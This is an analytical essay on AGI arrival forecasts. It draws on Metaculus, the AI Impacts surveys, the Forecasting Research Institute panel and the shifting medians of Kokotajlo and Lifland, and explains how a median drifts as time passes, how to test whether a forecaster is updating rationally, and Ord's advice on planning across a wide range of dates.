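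The "first general AI system" has to do more, including passing a two-hour Turing test with images and audio in which the judges try to expose the machine. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies this requirement.

The August 2025 figures come from two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Metaculus listed the later figures in June and October 2026.

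| Event | Date of forecast | Middle half of the distribution | Median date | Median remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | August 2025 | January 2026 to June 2030 | April 2027 | 1.6 years |
| | June 2026 | November 2026 to March 2032 | June 2028 | 2.0 years |
| | October 2026 | September 2026 to November 2029 | September 2027 | 0.9 years |
| First general AI system | August 2025 | November 2027 to December 2041 | July 2032 | 6.9 years |
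| | June 2026 | March 2029 to June 2041 | February 2033 | 6.7 years |
| | October 2026 | March 2028 to October 2036 | November 2030 | 4 years |

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved 14 months later. Less than ten months had passed, so the wait grew. The August distribution implied an even larger move if no such system arrived by late June 2026. If we spread its probability evenly between the published quartiles, about a third of it fell before then. Removing that third and rescaling the rest gives a median of about May 2029, almost a year later than the median published in June. For the first general AI system, the same calculation gives about spring 2034, against a published median of February 2033. On both questions, whatever forecasters learned during those months, apart from the fact that the system had not arrived, seems to have made them expect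 it sooner.

After June the medians moved earlier, by nine months for weakly general AI and by more than two years for the harder standard. Waiting alone can never move a median earlier, so either the forecasters were reacting to news or different people were forecasting.

In October, the lower quartile of forecasts for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Forecasters can reasonably keep some probability on past dates because, under the question's original wording, the arrival date is the day someone first publicly describes the system, even if judges accept it only later.

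These movements are small beside those of the early 2020s. According to The Decoder, the forecast date for weakly general AI was at one point January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought cites a chart on which the forecast wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The passing of time accounts for five of those 45 years, and revisions to the forecast date account for the other 40.

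### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers four times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, and its forecasts assume that science continues without disruption, according to the group's report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of all four rounds, including one that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

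| Survey | Date with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait fell by 27 years over eight calendar years. The passage of time accounts for eight of those 27 years, and the other 19 came from forecasters moving the date earlier. Twelve of the 19 came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

The dates in these forecasts are much less certain than the direction in which they have moved. In the latest round, researchers asked when machines could do every *occupation* gave a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too, so the gap makes little sense. The wording of the question moved the answer three times as far as eight years of AI progress did. AI Impacts kept the wording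 of the task question the same, so the shift in its answer from 2061 to 2042 is better evidence of how opinion has changed than either date is of when such machines will arrive.

Survey results also depend on who responds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since the survey invites researchers who have published papers and those companies publish less than they used to. About 10% of the 19,874 invitations in the latest round led to a response, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of those responses.

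A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gives later dates for a different standard. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the panel's April and May 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave 2050, about 24 years away. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they leave out the chance that it comes later or never.

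The panel also forecast when an AI model would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public. The experts therefore expect AGI about twenty years after that milestone. They seem to disagree with people who expect AGI by 2030 mostly about how much is left to do after AI can complete such tasks, and less about how soon it will.

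### The authors of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*, have a much longer public record than most forecasters. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The earliest medians are rough. For example, Kokotajlo's median of 2070 is a later interpretation of the 30% chance by 2040 he had given for a similar event. Where the list gives only a year, the table uses the middle of that year.

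| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Remaining | Lifland's median | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 years | no record | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 8 years | 2060 | 39 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 3.5 years | 2038 | 14.5 years |
| Turn of 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 years | 2032 | 7.5 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3.2 years | 2031 | 6.2 years |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4.6 years | 2035 | 9.6 years |
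| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 years | January 2035 | 9 years |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | 3 years | about mid-2033 | 7 years |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. Two years without AGI should, on their own, have pushed it later. Either he kept getting news that favoured an earlier date, or the change was too small to show in a forecast rounded to whole years.

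During 2025 his median moved three and a half years later and the wait nearly doubled. The passing of the year can explain little of that shift. If he had given AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2025, ruling out that year would have moved his median to what had been his 57.5th percentile. On the curve he published a year later, the 57.5th percentile is less than a year after the 50th. At the time, he attributed the change mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He also thought that slower gains from training on ever more data had probably shaped his intuitions.

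In early 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had delayed its forecast. The project complained that the newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median or with the output of a model. When its AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, 2027 was the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028.

Three months later, both median dates were about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including METR's revised measurements and the strong results of new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought necessary for fully automated coding from three years of work to one.

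In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again, but the forecasts were now conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Only some of the forecasters had assumed this before. Leaving out possible slowdowns makes a date earlier even if no belief about the technology has changed, so anyone who extends the table past April 2026 has to work out how much of a change comes from the new condition.

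### Kokotajlo's curve, one presidential term at a time

Ord split the distribution that Kokotajlo published in early 2026 by American presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that AI of this standard arrives before the current term ends in January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later dates.

If we spread each share evenly over its term, the median falls in July 2031. After the first 28%, reaching 50% takes another 22 of the next term's 35 percentage points, or about two and a half years of that term. Kokotajlo's own median was December 2030, because his probability is not spread evenly. In March 2026, when Ord's essay appeared, the median wait by this approximation was 5.3 years.

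Now suppose that January 2029 arrives without the event and nobody has learned anything else. The remaining shares add up to 72%, so the new median is the date by which half of that, 36 percentage points, has accumulated. The next term accounts for 35 points, and the last point takes about four months of the term after it, which puts the median in May 2033. The median has moved 22 months later over 34 months, and the wait has shrunk to 4.3 years.

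| No arrival by | Chance in the next presidential term | Median date | Median remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 28% (rest of present term) | July 2031 | 5.3 years |
| January 2029 | 49% | May 2033 | 4.3 years |
| January 2033 | 35% | mid-2042 | 9.5 years |
| January 2037 | 17% | early 2049 | 12 years |

If the event has not happened by January 2033 either, only 37% of the original probability is left. Half of that is 18.5 points, and the following term accounts for just 13, so the median falls after January 2037. Kokotajlo's 10% chance of a wait of more than 25 years leaves about 14 points for the years from 2037 to 2051. If those points are spread evenly, the median falls in mid-2042, and the median wait has more than doubled. Even if the years after 2037 were each as likely as those just before, which is a much more favourable assumption, the median wait in January 2033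 would still have grown, to 5.7 years.

This median moves from 2031 to 2033 and then to 2042 without the forecaster changing their mind, as happened with the earlier forecaster who had the ten-year window. Similarly, the AI Futures Project told a reader that if AI appeared to be further off than its forecasters had thought, they might become less confident about when it would come, because their uncertainty would spread over more of the later years.

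In other distributions, the median shifts faster. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If 2027 ends without AGI, ruling out the dates that have passed moves his median to the old 62.5th percentile. Assuming the probability between 2034 and 2045 is spread evenly, that falls in mid-2040, more than five years after his original median.

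### Telling drift from error

When a forecaster's date keeps moving later, the cause may be such drift or it may be error. The two are easier to tell apart in the probability of arrival by a fixed date than in the forecast date itself.

On Kokotajlo's distribution, the chance of arrival before January 2033 was 63% in March 2026. By January 2029 it will be 100% if the AI has arrived, which has a probability of 28%, and otherwise 35/72, or 49%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

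0.28 × 100% + 0.72 × 49% = 63%.

Kokotajlo should expect his 63% to fall in 72% of cases, because the larger rise in the other 28% balances the fall. Forecasters make a mistake when they expect the average of their future forecasts to differ from their current one. Suppose Kokotajlo also expected that, if AI had not arrived by 2029, disappointing news would have lowered his figure to 40% instead of 49%. His average would then be 57%, so he should already be giving 57% instead of 63%.

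To judge a receding forecast, we can take the earlier distribution, remove the dates that have passed and compare the result with the new forecast. The difference is the forecaster's response to news. A single revision to a later date than the old distribution implied is no sign of error, but a forecaster who responds to news in the same direction year after year should have anticipated it. On Metaculus, the response over the ten months to June 2026 was toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's was toward later dates in 2025 and earlier ones in April 2026, so his record shows no steady bias. The AI Impacts surveys have moved earlier three times in a row, which is more suspicious. But three revisions are few, most of the movement came in one of them, and the run could be luck.

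Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a more general test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It can detect a forecaster who overreacts in both directions, whose errors would cancel in a test for steady drift. They measure how much a probability p moves by adding up the squares of its changes, and they measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who updates correctly,

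expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty.

The reason is short. If p₀ is the probability now and p₁ the probability later, the average of p₁ must equal p₀. The average squared change is then the average of p₁² minus p₀², and the average fall in p(1 − p) is the same quantity. Kokotajlo's 63% gives an example. Over the period to January 2029, the expected movement is

0.28 × 0.37² + 0.72 × 0.144² = 0.053.

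His uncertainty starts at 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233 and falls by an average of 0.053, to 0.180. Someone whose probabilities swing widely over many forecasts without approaching 0% or 100% is reacting too strongly to news, while someone who becomes nearly certain after hardly any movement was probably too unsure at the start.

We can apply the test to the Metaculus question about the first general AI system. Interpolating between the quartiles gives a 50% chance of arrival by July 2032 in the August 2025 forecast, 46% in June 2026 and 57% that October. The probability never changed by more than 11 points, although the median date became seven months later and then more than two years earlier. The squared changes add up to 0.013, while the uncertainty fell by only 0.005. That is more movement than the test allows on average, but one short series is very weak evidence. The total should average 0.25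 by the time the question is settled, so nearly all of the expected movement is still to come.

The test needs many settled questions, and the arrival of AGI can be at most one of them. A forecaster's habits are easier to check on questions with a short wait. For example, in the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed, so some answers may reflect it. A record of such forecasts and their revisions could show whether someone overreacts to each new model, but not whether they chose the right threshold for AGI.

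### What to do with a wide range of dates

Ord thinks people argue too much about whether AGI is near or far, and should plan for both. One of his reasons is that well-informed people have disagreed for years, so anyone with a narrow range of dates has to believe they see the matter more clearly than equally informed colleagues. He adds that most of these colleagues have wide ranges themselves. In each of the leading forecasts of transformative AI that Epoch AI collected in 2023, the 10th and 90th percentiles were at least 50 years apart. Ord's own 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

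The early dates need attention even when the range is wide. Ord compares a government minister who ignores them to the mayor of a town beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor has to prepare for an eruption even though experts find it credible that there won't be one. Waiting for a clearer date doesn't help, since the date may become clear only when the event is about to begin. Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to do much more about early arrival.

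Ord's advice to people who already work on AI risk is nearly the opposite. He suspects that many of them are counting on transformative AI arriving early, rather than just preparing in case it does. If it comes in 2035, there will have been two more US presidential elections, and different companies, or a different country, may be in the lead. Plans built around today's leaders could be useless. Slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students, would have had time to succeed. In 2009 Ord helped start Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and it took 17 years to pass 10,000 members.

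Ord considers a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 47% chance of arrival within five years of March 2026, assuming the probability for the next term is spread evenly across it, so the book keeps only 53%. To compete with work that has an immediate effect, the book would have to be about 1.9 times as valuable on Kokotajlo's figures, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's.

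Some people accept that the range is wide but still think most work should aim at the early dates. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on its dangers, so each person's contribution counts for more. An early arrival is easier to plan for because the world will still resemble the present one, and it is probably more dangerous because society will be less prepared. They also expect work aimed at early dates to remain mostly useful if AI comes late, whereas slow projects are of little use if it comes early. Ord accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and says this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

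How far this should shift the balance depends on how much more an hour of work achieves if AI arrives early. Using Kokotajlo's figures, suppose people divide their effort in proportion to probability times effect. If work aimed at the present term has twice the effect of work aimed at any later date, the present term should get 44% of the effort instead of 28%. It should get more than half only if the effect is more than 2.6 times as large. With Ord's 1 in 5 chance for the next five years, the effect would have to be more than four times as large. People who agree about the dates can still disagree about whether to write the book if they estimate these effects differently.
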